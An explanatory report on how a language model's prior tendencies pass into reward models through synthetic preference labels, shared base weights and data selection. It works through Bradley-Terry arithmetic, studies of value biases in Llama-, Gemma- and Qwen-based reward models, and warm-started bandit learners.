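# How a language model's priors carry into rewards learned from its early synthetic data

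## How a reward is learned, and where a model's assumptions can enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems towards goals that people can recognise but find hard to write as a formula. People compare pairs of outputs and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from those choices to score outputs, and developers then train the first system to earn high scores.

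Often a language model compares answers at the start, and people join in later. The early data then carries that model's prior, meaning the tendencies it acquired in its own training, such as a preference for cautious or long answers. Whether later human data removes those tendencies from the reward depends first on how the scores are produced.

### From comparisons to a score

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games. Three processes ran side by side. An agent acted to maximise a predicted reward. A person compared pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip without having to score either one. The program refitted the neural network that predicted the reward to all the comparisons collected so far. With 900 comparisons, gathered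 in under an hour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips, for which it is hard to write a reward by hand.

With language models the clips become answers. A preference pair is two answers to one prompt, with a label saying which is better. To get from labels to scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 for inferring strengths from pairwise contests. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

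P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only the difference between scores matters, so a single score has no meaning by itself. Adding the same constant to every score leaves every probability unchanged.

Training lowers a loss, a number that is large when the scores fit the labels badly. The loss for each pair is −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that a judge prefers A is sigmoid(1), about 0.73. If the label favours A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the label favours B, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31. The loss also changes faster with the gap in the second case (at a rate of 0.73 against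 0.27), so a label that contradicts the current scores pushes them nearly three times as hard as one that matches them.

Over many labels, these pushes balance when the predicted probability matches the share of labels favouring the cautious answer. If 80% of the labels on some kind of pair favour it, the loss is lowest at a predicted probability of 0.8, which requires a gap of log(0.8/0.2), about 1.39, in favour of caution. If 40% do, the best gap is log(0.4/0.6), about −0.41, and the incautious answer scores higher. The 50% point, where the gap changes sign, matters most because a system trained to earn reward gains from caution whenever the gap is positive, however small.

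*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this procedure as "logistic regression on reward differences" and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of worth. Human preferences also do not fit a single number very well. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, they drift during labelling, depend on how the question is framed, and can be circular when the choices are complex. So a reward model trained only on human labels is still an approximation of them. In what follows, correcting a language model's prior means moving the scores to where human comparisons would have put them, which is a more modest standard than getting them right.

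### Why the first labels often come from a model

Cost is the most obvious reason to collect preference judgements from a language model instead of from people. Lambert estimates that one piece of human preference data in 2026 costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt. A frontier language model supplies a comparable judgement for less than a cent.

Human data is also slow. By Lambert's account, a typical contract with a data vendor delivers weekly batches over six weeks, and a fairly small one costs around $500,000. The early batches are used largely for calibration, and the buyer can expect to discard more of them than of the later ones. Work in sought-after fields such as mathematics and coding must be booked weeks ahead. A team using a language model can change the instructions and have new labels the same day, and many new teams skip human data altogether. As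 ordinary good practice, Lambert advises trying AI feedback first, and he expects operations that grow to add human feedback eventually, which is the sequence this report examines.

Before a user makes a first choice, an agent that learns the user's preferences from their choices has only its prior to go on. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) describes this as the "cold start problem". Records of other people's choices would help, but a new product has none.

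As a rule of thumb, Lambert describes human preference data as high-noise and low-bias, and synthetic preference data (labels or examples written by a model) as low-noise and high-bias. Random disagreements between human annotators partly cancel out. A model's bias recurs across its labels, so adding more of them makes the estimate steadier but no more accurate, and that steadiness can easily be mistaken for quality.

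### Three routes for a model's prior

The first route, *starting weights*, exists even when humans provide every label. Developers usually build a reward model from an already trained language model, the base model, by replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number. *ToolRM* (2025) describes this approach as typical. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), for example, started from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an openly available chat model. Its developers trained it on human preference pairs for one epoch, a single pass through the data, and found that longer training gave no improvement. Lambert reports that one epoch is the most common practice because further passes risk overfitting. Such short training leaves much of the base model in place, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces value biases in reward models back to their base models.

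A model's assumptions can enter most obviously through *synthetic examples and labels*. In the simplest design, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), one model writes two answers to a prompt and a strong model picks the better one. Other designs don't need a model to compare the answers. A developer can request one answer with a prompt that encourages good behaviour and another with a prompt that encourages bad behaviour, then label them accordingly. *RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) has the model write one answer, then tells it to write a second that is better or worse, with a list of qualities to vary, such as helpfulness and relevance. The model's prior then shapes what it writes when asked for a "better" answer, so an auditor who checks only the labels will miss it.

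Wrong labels change the training objective as well as adding noise. Shen and colleagues show that training on a model's labels is equivalent to training on human-labelled data with every example reweighted. The weight is the probability that the labelling model gives the example's label, divided by the probability that people would give it. Where the two probabilities are equal, the weight is 1. Where the model prefers an answer that people would almost never choose, the divisor is near zero and the weight becomes very large. The training objective therefore differs most from the human one on pairs where people are surest and the model disagrees with them. Disagreements on close calls, which probably make up most of those visible in any audit, do much less damage.

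The last route is *the choice of which data to collect next*, and it is the easiest to overlook because every individual label can be correct. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the clips came from an agent already training on the current reward estimate, so the estimate affected what people saw. The program also drew ten times as many candidate pairs of clips as it needed and showed people the pairs on which its three separate reward predictors disagreed most. This is sensible when the predictors make different mistakes, but if all three make the same mistake about a pair, they agree, and the program does not prioritize that pair.

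When Christiano and colleagues trained an agent to play Pong using a reward learned only from comparisons collected at the start of training, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless identical volleys. In their Atari experiments, they trained the reward predictor for 200 epochs on the initial comparisons before the agent began learning, to reduce the chance of "irreversibly learning a bad policy" from an untrained predictor. They also asked for labels most often at the start and less often as training went on, to balance having a decent reward early against correcting it as the agent reached new situations.

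The same loop occurs more slowly in language-model development. Lambert writes that preference labels are thought to work best on answers from the current model or closely related ones, though he adds that the need for this is not well documented. Each new batch of human labels therefore compares answers that earlier rewards helped to shape. If an early reward has made nearly every answer cautious, people will mostly be choosing between cautious answers.

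### A counting example

A small calculation shows how far plain arithmetic can carry an early bias. A language model labels 1,000 pairs, each of which sets a cautious answer against a less cautious one, and favours the cautious answer 80% of the time. People would favour it 40% of the time. The figures are invented, though the direction is realistic: model judges do tend to rate refusals on ethical grounds more highly than human users rate them. The developer now adds n human labels and pools everything. The estimated share favouring caution is

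(800 + 0.4n) / (1,000 + n).

This is standard Bayesian updating. *Synthetic Priors* (Polson and Sokolov, 2026) builds on the statistician I. J. Good's 1950 idea that a prior belief is worth a certain number of imaginary observations. For yes-or-no data, the estimate is an average of the prior's mean and the observed share of yeses, weighted by the numbers of imaginary and real observations. Here the model's prior has a mean of 0.8 and counts as 1,000 observations, which are unusual only in that they were actually generated.

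The excess over the 40% human figure is 400 / (1,000 + n), so halving it requires doubling the whole pool. The table also shows the result when each synthetic label counts for a tenth of a human one.

| Human labels added | Estimate, synthetic labels at full weight | Estimate, synthetic labels at one tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 300 | 71% | 50% |
| 700 | 64% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 44% |
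| 3,000 | 50% | 41% |
| 7,000 | 45% | 41% |
| 39,000 | 41% | 40% |

If the thousand synthetic labels count at full weight, it takes 3,000 human labels to reach 50%, where the reward stops favouring caution, and 7,000 to reach 45%. If they count at one tenth, it takes 300 and 700. At Lambert's prices, the synthetic labels cost less than ten dollars, and the 3,000 human labels needed to offset them at full weight cost at least three thousand.

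Statisticians have long discounted borrowed data in this way. *AI-Powered Bayesian Inference* (O'Hagan and Ročková, 2025) describes priors built from AI-generated labels, in which each label's contribution is raised to a small power that serves as its weight. With yes-or-no data and a fixed weight, this means multiplying the counts by that weight, as *A basket trial design based on power priors* (2023) sets out for clinical trials. A weight of 0 discards the earlier data, and a weight of 1 gives ordinary updating (*From priors to performance*, 2026). Choosing the weight is hard. It can be learned from the data, and *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) finds that when old and new data conflict, the learned weight moves towards zero as both sets grow. But this method needs human data to detect the conflict, so it can't help while the synthetic labels are the only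 data.

In simple pooling, the synthetic labels get no extra influence from coming early, because the formula uses only totals. After 3,000 human labels, the estimate is 50% whether the synthetic labels came first, last or shuffled among the human ones. The synthetic labels affect the estimate because there are a thousand of them and they lean one way.

Whether data comes early matters only if something outside the arithmetic depends on order. The training procedure may do so, as it can in neural networks that adjust their weights step by step. An early reward may determine what data is collected next. Or the developer may reuse the partly trained model to write or filter later data, which would pass the model's leanings at that point into the new examples. An experiment that finds an effect of early synthetic data has not shown an effect of order unless it rules out the quantity of that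 data as the cause.

### Delay, residue, amplification and lock-in

"The bias persisted" can describe several quite different situations, and the example separates them.

The table shows *delay*, in which the early assumption fades slowly as human data accumulates. After 1,000 human labels the estimate is still 20 points too high, and a developer who stopped there would ship a reward that favours caution against people's wishes. More labels would correct this. A $500,000 contract at $10 a label buys 50,000 labels, which would be enough if they all addressed this one question, but they have to cover every subject the assistant deals with. If one pair in fifty compares a cautious answer with an incautious one, only 1,000 of the labels are relevant, and the budget runs out with the estimate still at 60%.

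*Residue* is any part of the early assumption that remains once further training no longer changes it. Suppose the developer trains the assistant on the reward after 1,000 human labels, and from then on the assistant gives only cautious answers. No later label compares a cautious answer with one that isn't, so the estimate stays at 60% however many more labels people provide.

*Amplification* means that the early assumption grows because the learner's outputs become its next training data. If the reward model starts from the same 60% estimate and labels 1,000 new pairs by always choosing the higher-scoring answer, all 1,000 labels favour caution. Cautious labels then make up 2,200 of the 3,000 in the pool, or 73%. A second such round raises the share to 80% and a third to 84%, above where the original model began.

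Adding human labels does not necessarily stop this. If every round adds 1,000 human labels and 1,000 from the reward model, the new labels favour caution 70% of the time (400 human labels plus all 1,000 of the others, out of 2,000), and the estimate keeps climbing towards 70% however long the process runs. If the developer instead waits until 4,000 human labels are in before starting the same loop, the estimate at that point is 48%. Because this is below half, the reward model's labels all go against caution, and the estimate drifts down towards 20%. People actually favour caution 40% of the time in both cases, so a small difference in when the loop starts determines whether the reward overstates or understates their preference for it.

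Reuse amplifies a leaning when the reward model always picks the single best answer, but not when it labels pairs in proportion to its estimate, choosing caution 60% of the time when the estimate is 60%. With proportional labeling, the mixed loop only copies the leaning and still approaches 40%, but more slowly. It needs about 5,000 human labels to reach 50%, while plain pooling needs 3,000.

*Lock-in* is residue or amplification that ordinary amounts of later real data do not remove. A delay, however long, is not lock-in by itself, and neither is every residue. In the case where the assistant gave only cautious answers, a developer who noticed could commission 2,000 pairs that each compare a cautious answer with one that is not, which by the formula would bring the estimate down to 50%. This case is lock-in if the reward barely moves after training on those labels; if it shifts as predicted,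 the assumption had persisted for lack of the right data. Each case needs a figure for "ordinary", since enough data, or retraining from scratch, can presumably undo almost anything.

A single measurement cannot distinguish delay, residue and amplification. An estimate of 60% after 1,000 human labels fits delay, early residue and amplification that has not yet begun equally well. An experimenter can distinguish them by training two reward models on the same human labels, one with the synthetic start and one without, and measuring the gap between them as the human data grows. The gap keeps shrinking towards zero under delay, levels off above zero despite further training under residue, and widens from round to round under amplification. If amplification is the cause, the gap should stop widening once people replace the model as the source of new data. To test for lock-in, the experimenter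 also adds a stated quantity of human labels aimed at the disputed point and measures the gap again.

Two more comparisons help to find the cause of the leaning. Training on the same labels in shuffled order shows whether their order had an effect beyond their number. Repeating the run from a different base model shows how much of the leaning was in the weights before training on the labels.

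## Reward models trained on the same preferences from different base models

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, presented by an Oxford-led group at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, compared reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, two families of openly available language models. Reward models built on Llama scored words about personal achievement relatively higher, while those built on Gemma favored words about relationships. Training on identical preference pairs narrowed the gap but often did not close it.

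### Scoring every possible one-word answer

The method comes from an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every possible one-token answer, a method they call exhaustive token search. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes. It can be a short word, part of a longer one, a punctuation mark or a scrap of code. Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary and Gemma 2 about 256,000, so a program can score and sort them all without anyone choosing beforehand which answers to check.

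They applied it to ten reward models from RewardBench, a public leaderboard that tests how often a reward model scores the better answer higher. One developer had trained two of the ten on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "love", followed closely by "wonder" and "hope". The one built on Llama put "freedom" first, and also ranked "opportunity" and "discovery" high. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model's lowest scores went mostly to fragments of computer code.

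Two examples are weak evidence, and the first statistical results were mixed. On its own, the choice of base model explained 27% of the variation in how similarly two reward models ranked the tokens. When Christian and colleagues added leaderboard position to the analysis, the effect of base model nearly disappeared, with a coefficient of 0.05 compared with 0.69 for leaderboard position. But the three highest-placed models in the sample all used Gemma and the next six all used Llama, so the two explanations were hard to separate with only ten models.

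### Agency and communion

The 2026 study replaced individual words with lists that psychologists had validated. The "Big Two" dictionary sorts words into two categories: agency, the pursuit of individual goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"), and communion, relationships with others ("love", "family", "friendship"). Its compilers built on research into recommendation letters, which tend to describe women in more communal terms than men.

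The researchers also expanded the original question into 54 prompts. Half asked for the best thing, combining three adjectives ("greatest", "best" and "most good") with three endings ("ever", "in the world" and "of all time") and three ways of requesting a single word. The other half asked for the worst thing in the same way. Scores from different reward models are not on a common scale, so they compared word ranks.

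On the positive prompts, the six Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the four Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On the negative prompts, both differences reversed. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation, was 0.40 to 0.43, which psychologists would call a small-to-medium effect. If the ranks followed bell curves, a random draw from the higher group would rank above one from the lower group about 61% of the time, so the tendency is real but predicts the rank of any single word poorly.

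The top of the ranking matters more than the average because training pushes an assistant towards the highest-scoring answers. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens shared by both vocabularies, the Gemma-based models averaged five communion (relationship) words and no agency (achievement) words. The Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. Communion words still outnumbered agency words in the Llama-based models, so their "preference for agency" is only relative to the Gemma-based models.

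The reversal on negative prompts rules out the explanation that some words score higher merely because they are common. Christian and colleagues found that frequent words scored higher in most of their ten reward models, and suspected that this bias came from the base model's training to predict text. Such a bias would raise a word's score whether the question asked for the best thing or the worst.

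Something similar may explain part of the study's results with a second dictionary, which covers five moral themes. Llama-based models ranked authority words higher than Gemma-based models did on both kinds of prompt, while Gemma-based models ranked loyalty and sanctity words higher on both. These three results are hard to interpret as values because the rankings didn't reverse when the question did, as they had for words about agency, communion and care.

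### Tracing the difference to the base models

Public reward models differ in their training data and methods as well as their base models, so the researchers looked for the same pattern in the underlying language models. They took the 82 agency and communion nouns that are single tokens in both models' vocabularies and compared the probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B assigned to them as answers. The pattern appeared in the instruction-tuned versions, which developers had trained to follow requests, and in the pretrained versions, which had learned only to predict text. At least some of the difference therefore predates instruction tuning.

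The researchers then treated the difference between two language models as if it were itself a reward. This uses a standard result about RLHF. Write π(y|x) for the probability that a model gives answer y to prompt x. Training usually seeks the model π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π_base),

where E is the average over the model's own answers. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_base) over those answers. It is zero when the two models match and grows as they separate, so the second term penalises moving away from the base model. A large β makes the penalty weak. Collecting terms turns the whole expression into

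(1/β) [log Z(x) − KL(π ‖ π_r)], with π_r(y|x) = π_base(y|x) exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x).

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1, and it does not depend on π. The expression is therefore largest when the remaining divergence is zero, which happens when π equals π_r. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = (1/β) log [π_r(y|x) / π_base(y|x)] + (1/β) log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cannot affect their order. The algebra also holds even if no one trained π_r from π_base. For any two models that give nonzero probability to the same answers, the log ratio defines the reward that would turn the first into the second.

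Notation for β varies between papers, which can cause mistakes. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* starts from exp(βr), as above, but writes the implicit reward with β multiplying the log ratio. That form follows from the other common convention, exp(r/β), in which β is the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) use this convention in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The slip changes the size of the reward but not the ranking of answers, because β is a positive constant.

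The largest raw log ratios mostly belong to tokens that neither model would print in practice. For example, a token with a probability of one in a trillion under Gemma and one in a billion under Llama scores about 6.9 before scaling. The researchers therefore multiplied each log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models. To check this weighted score, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and all ten ranked at the top. The weighted score is no longer the reward in the formula, but it picks out differences that a user could see.

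In the comparison from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" had the highest score in the shared vocabulary, and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting mark. This result is more striking than the comparison of word lists because nobody had selected these words for the test. The researchers repeated the test for all 21 pairings of seven Llama 3 models and three Gemma 2 models, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in every pairing.

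The gap also tended to grow with model size. Some of that growth may come from the weighting, since a model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer will produce larger scores. The implicit reward is calculated from the models' own probabilities, so it isn't independent evidence of the difference between them.

### How the same prior enters twice

The formula for π_r has an awkward consequence when the reward model shares a base with the assistant it trains. Suppose the learned reward is the sum of two parts: h, which the human comparisons support, and b, a leaning left over from the base model. For two answers A and B, the odds after training satisfy

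log [π_r(A) / π_r(B)] = log [π_base(A) / π_base(B)] + β[h(A) − h(B)] + β[b(A) − b(B)].

The base model's prior appears in the first term, because training starts from that model and penalises moving away from it. The prior also appears in the last term, through the reward.

In a hypothetical example, a base model answers "freedom" twice as often as "love", while people have no preference, so h is equal for the two. With an accurate reward, the ratio after training is still 2 to 1. If the reward model has inherited a gap of 0.5 in favour of "freedom" and β is 4, the last term adds 2 to the log odds and the ratio becomes about 15 to 1. A reward model from another family, with an equal gap in favour of "love", would make "love" almost four times as common as "freedom".

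Korbak and colleagues describe training with a penalty for moving away from the base model as Bayesian updating, in which the base model supplies the prior and the reward supplies the evidence. On that view, a reward model built on the same base carries some of the prior into the evidence. The penalty doesn't cause this, and weakening it makes the problem worse by giving the reward model's inherited leaning more influence.

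Taking the reward model from a different family than the assistant may avoid counting the same prior twice, but it can also make the assistant perform worse. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a harder successor to the leaderboard, reports training an assistant with 17 reward models using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. Results on general tasks fell sharply when the reward model and the assistant had different starting points, even if both descended from the same pretrained Llama model and differed only in later training. Developers therefore have a practical reason to start both from the same model, even though its prior then affects the assistant both directly and through the reward.

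### Training on identical data

The Oxford-led group trained its own reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B to isolate the effect of the base model. It trained both on the same preference pairs with the same settings: the Bradley-Terry loss, two passes through the data and 16 pairs per step. The Skywork data set supplied about 77,000 pairs, and Unified Feedback supplied samples of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000. The researchers saved the models every 1,000 steps and repeated the token search on each saved copy.

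If two reward models still differ after training on the same preferences, the difference must come from their starting weights. It is not evidence about the effect of synthetic data, because both models learned from the same labels, whether people or a model wrote them. The difference could come from pretraining, instruction tuning or both, since reward training began after both stages, but the earlier comparison of probabilities suggests that pretraining contributes.

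In the Skywork run, the gap between the two models was widest at the first checkpoint and narrowed over the next few. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors", while the Llama-based model did the opposite. The rankings stabilised about a third of the way through training, but a gap remained. At 16 pairs per step, neither model had yet seen the whole data set, so repeated examples did not cause the plateau.

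Across runs of different lengths, the final gap was smaller with more data, and around 100,000 preference pairs were enough to mitigate it. The source of the data made little difference.

The plateau within one run looks like residue, but the improvement across runs looks like delay. The training schedule may explain this discrepancy. Developers commonly shrink the size of each update as a run proceeds, which can stop a model's scores from changing before the data has finished correcting them. Continuing the Skywork run on fresh pairs, with the updates restored to full size, would help test this explanation.

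The results were less encouraging for a third reward model, which the researchers trained from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. It favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based model did. Its distance from the Llama-based model did not shrink during the Skywork run and if anything grew. Any growth was not amplification, because none of the models' outputs became training data. With 106,000 pairs of Unified Feedback, the Qwen-based model still differed from both the others. The figure of 100,000 pairs therefore applies to one combination of base models and is not a reliable guide for others.

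In the other case, another team had trained two public reward models on more than 630,000 preference pairs, and the models still showed a striking gap. That team used a regulariser, an extra loss term that preserves the base model's ability to generate text and probably also preserves its leanings. No one has run the same training without the regulariser, so the cause remains a guess. The "Love" and "Freedom" models come from this same family, which may make them an unusually clear example of inheritance.

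At the human-label prices given earlier, 100,000 pairs would cost between $100,000 and $1 million, but model-written labels make that number easy to reach. One of the training sets in *RewardBench 2* contains 270,000 pairs that GPT-4o judged, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used 26 million pairs that people and models curated together. A developer who dilutes the base model's prior with model-labelled pairs may be replacing it with the labelling model's prior.

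The study does not establish how a value in the base model's weights affects the reward model's scores, but there is a plausible explanation. The base model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, and the new last layer computes a score from them. Preference labels determine the scores of answers similar to the ones people compared. The score of any other answer depends on which answers the base model represents with similar numbers. Few preference pairs are likely to compare freedom with love, so the base model would mostly determine which of the two scores higher.

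### Evidence from full-length answers

Reward models normally score paragraphs, so one-word answers are an unusual test of them. *RewardBench 2* provides the best independent check. A separate group trained 120 reward models for it, varying the base model, the data and the settings. Among those trained on the same combined set of roughly 350,000 preference pairs, the best from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 89.6 on safety and the best from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 79.8. The safety score includes preferring a refusal when a request is dangerous. On mathematics, Qwen scored higher, with 71.6 against 61.7 for Llama. The safety gap is closer to a difference in values than the mathematics gap is, although safety items also test whether a model understands the request.

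The same work shows that, within a model family, it matters whether the reward model starts from a pretrained or an instruction-tuned model. A reward model built on the pretrained Llama scored 82.7 on safety, about seven points below one built on the instruction-tuned version. Reward models thus inherit what their starting model learned from the company's instruction tuning as well as from pretraining.

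Using 977 prompts and answers from eight language models, the group also found that reward models ranked their own base model's answers slightly higher than other reward models did. In both this test and the token results, a reward model scores text higher if its base model would have been likely to write it.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested three reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, which were trained on the same 26 million pairs from different base models. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise get right, the version built on Llama 8B favored that answer 31% of the time, compared with 24% for the version built on Qwen 8B and 43% for a much smaller Qwen version. The base model still made a difference after 26 million pairs, but size within the Qwen family made a bigger one. Because the study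 tested only one reward model for each base, chance could account for some of the difference between the two 8B models.

Fein and colleagues also measured whether scores rose or fell as an answer more closely resembled a particular language model's writing. Scores correlated with resemblance in all five reward models tested, but weakly, with an average correlation of about 0.1 and individual correlations reaching 0.2 to 0.4. This is poor evidence for inherited weights in particular, because the language models whose styles correlated with scores had also written many of the answers in common preference data sets, and a reward model could have learned the styles from that data.

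### The same pattern in finished assistants

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, reached a similar conclusion by studying assistants instead of reward models. They combined two base models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) with two preference data sets and two training methods, and tested each of the eight combinations at regular points in training.

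The test came from a psychology experiment on politeness. Someone has baked a cake, the speaker privately rates it from one to five stars, and the model must choose which of eight phrases the speaker would say. From many of these choices, the researchers estimated how much weight the model placed on being informative, on being kind, and on how the speaker would appear to others.

The largest changes happened in the first quarter of training. Reward models built on Qwen kept a higher weight on being informative than those built on Llama, with either data set and either method. As expected, training on HH-RLHF, a human-labelled set that emphasises harmlessness, led to more weight on kindness than training on UltraFeedback, a synthetic set that emphasises truthfulness and following instructions. The choice of data shifted the models from both bases but did not eliminate the difference between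 them. Since the two sets differ in subject as well as in who labelled them, the result does not isolate the effect of human versus synthetic labels.

With PPO, all four combinations converged on about the same balance between the informativeness and the kindness that the speaker wanted to project, but with direct preference optimisation (DPO) they remained different. The PPO runs all used the same reward model, built on Llama 3. DPO has no separate reward model and instead uses the log ratio derived above as its reward, measured against the assistant's own starting point. Sharing a reward model removes one of the two ways base models can make assistants differ, so the double-entry argument would predict the convergence under PPO. However, this is only one quantity in a small experiment, and Murthy and colleagues found few other differences between the methods.

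### How far the inference reaches

The most serious objection is probably to the format of the one-word test. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that five reward models scored between 0.42 and 0.59 on a set of moral comparisons, which is about chance. A template with an instruction suited to the task raised their scores to between 0.69 and 0.79. The Oxford-led study used 54 prompts, which protects against quirks of wording, but they are all essentially the same question in the same unusual format.

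Some of the highest-scoring tokens are hard to interpret as values. After training, the Qwen-based model gave its top score on the question about the greatest thing ever to "ERCHANTABILITY", apparently a fragment of a word from software licences. The researchers point to earlier searches over longer answers that found similar patterns, but those searches centred on a Gemma-based model, so they could not show whether the difference between model families persists in longer answers. The evidence for ordinary answers therefore comes largely from RewardBench 2, which does not measure agency or communion.

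Training runs also vary by chance. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models that shared a frozen base model and training data and differed only in their last layers. Their scores for the same answers had an average variance above 4. Some of that disagreement is harmless, since only the differences between one model's scores for different answers matter. Because of the rest, a difference between any one pair of reward models may be due to chance. The Llama-Gemma difference is less likely than most to be chance, since it appeared in public reward models from several developers and again in the controlled runs.

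The controlled runs may overstate how much of the base model's influence persists through training. They used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. For a 2,048-by-2,048 block of weights, a correction of the rank used here has about 3% as many parameters as the block. Updating every weight might remove more of the base model's influence. The trained models also had only two or three billion parameters. Larger models could start with stronger priors but also learn more from each preference pair, so it is uncertain how the results would change with size.

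The gap between two reward models does not measure how far either is from human judgement. They could converge on the same mistake, or stay apart because one of them is right. Christian and colleagues compared their ten reward models with rankings of about 7,500 things, people and ideas that some 12,500 volunteers had made on a website. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the models agreed with each other at 0.55 on average and with the volunteers at only 0.29. The volunteers put "Universe" first, while the models placed it around 320th. These volunteers do not represent humanity, but the comparison shows how much error reward models from different families can share. A test that only compares families would miss this shared error.

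Two experiments would connect these results to the question of lock-in. The first is the targeted test described earlier, which adds a few thousand human labels directly comparing answers about agency with answers about communion and then measures the gap again.

The second design would vary the source of the labels along with the base model. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) does this for irrational biases in language models, swapping instruction data between pretrained models to see whether a bias comes from the model or the data. For reward models, that would mean training Llama and Gemma each on Llama's labels and on Gemma's labels, then training all four resulting models on the same human labels.

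## Preference learners that start from a language model's guesses

Every reward model in the experiments above started from a trained language model, so some of its assumptions were already in its weights before any training on labels. A simple recommendation system instead learns a list of numbers describing what people like. If those numbers start at zero, any early assumption has to come from the data the developer supplies. Several groups have trained such systems on a language model's guesses about people and then on real choices.

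In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only that option's result. Its regret is the total it has lost compared with picking the best option every time.

A learner that has already trained on other data has a warm start rather than a cold one.

### How a confident learner misses the better option

Zhang, Agarwal and colleagues (2019), in *Warm-starting Contextual Bandits*, constructed a case in which a warm start does far more harm than good. Option A has a loss of 0.5 in both the starting data and reality, where lower is better. Option B has a loss of 0.5 + D/2 in the starting data but 0.5 − D/2 in reality, so B is better than A by exactly as much as the starting data makes it look worse. With D = 0.1, B's loss is 0.55 in the starting data and 0.45 in reality.

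The learner follows a common rule, the upper confidence bound (UCB). For each option it takes the average cost so far and subtracts an allowance for uncertainty, then picks the option with the lowest result. In the standard version the allowance is √(2 ln t / n), where t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of observations of that option. A rarely tried option gets a large allowance, which leads the learner to try it again, so the rule normally recovers from early bad luck.

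Suppose the starting data contains 8,000 examples, each giving the cost of both options. The learner counts these as its own observations, so A and B begin with the same small allowance for uncertainty. It picks A because A's average cost is 0.5 and B's is 0.55. The cost is 0.5, as expected, so it picks A again, with the same result. Picking A gives it no information about B, so B's average stays at 0.55 and its count at 8,000, even if that average is wrong.

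Until the learner tries B, B's allowance grows only through ln t, which rises slowly. The allowance must exceed the apparent gap of 0.05 before the learner will try B. That requires 2 ln t / 8,000 to exceed 0.0025, so ln t must exceed 10 and t must exceed about 22,000. Because A also has an allowance, the learner doesn't try B until about round 490,000. By then it has lost 0.05 in every round, for a regret of about 24,500. A learner that ignored the starting data would have picked A about 8,000 times in the same period, for a regret of about 400.

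Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this result. When the number of starting examples is on the order of 1/D³, the learner avoids the better option for a time that grows exponentially in 1/D, while a cold-start learner's regret grows only about as fast as 1/D. Halving D to 0.05 and increasing the starting examples to 64,000, in proportion to 1/D³, raises the minimum wait from 22,000 rounds to about 485 million.

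The assumption about B lasts because the learner doesn't collect the data that would correct it, not because B's average is especially hard to change. Forcing the learner to try B 8,000 times would lower the average to 0.5, level with A, as the pooling arithmetic in the counting example predicts. Even without forcing, once the learner tries B it keeps choosing it, because each real cost of 0.45 lowers the average by more than the extra observation lowers the allowance. Some random exploration helps, but slowly. A learner that relied only on random picks, made in 1.25% of rounds, would need about 1.3 million rounds to try B 8,000 times.

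### Simulated people as starting data

Alamdari, Cao and Wilson (2024), in *Jump Starting Bandits with LLM-Generated Prior Knowledge*, introduced warm-starting a bandit with preferences from a language model. They generated users with random traits, prompted the model to play each one, and recorded which of two options it picked. The bandit trained on those picks before it received any from real users.

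Their main test replayed a survey in which 1,970 Americans each made five choices between pairs of hypothetical COVID-19 vaccines that differed in efficacy, side effects and other attributes. For each pair, the learner predicted which vaccine the person preferred and then received feedback on whether it was right. Starting with data from 10,000 simulated users reduced regret over the first 1,000 choices by 19% to 20% compared with a cold start, whichever of four language models simulated the users.

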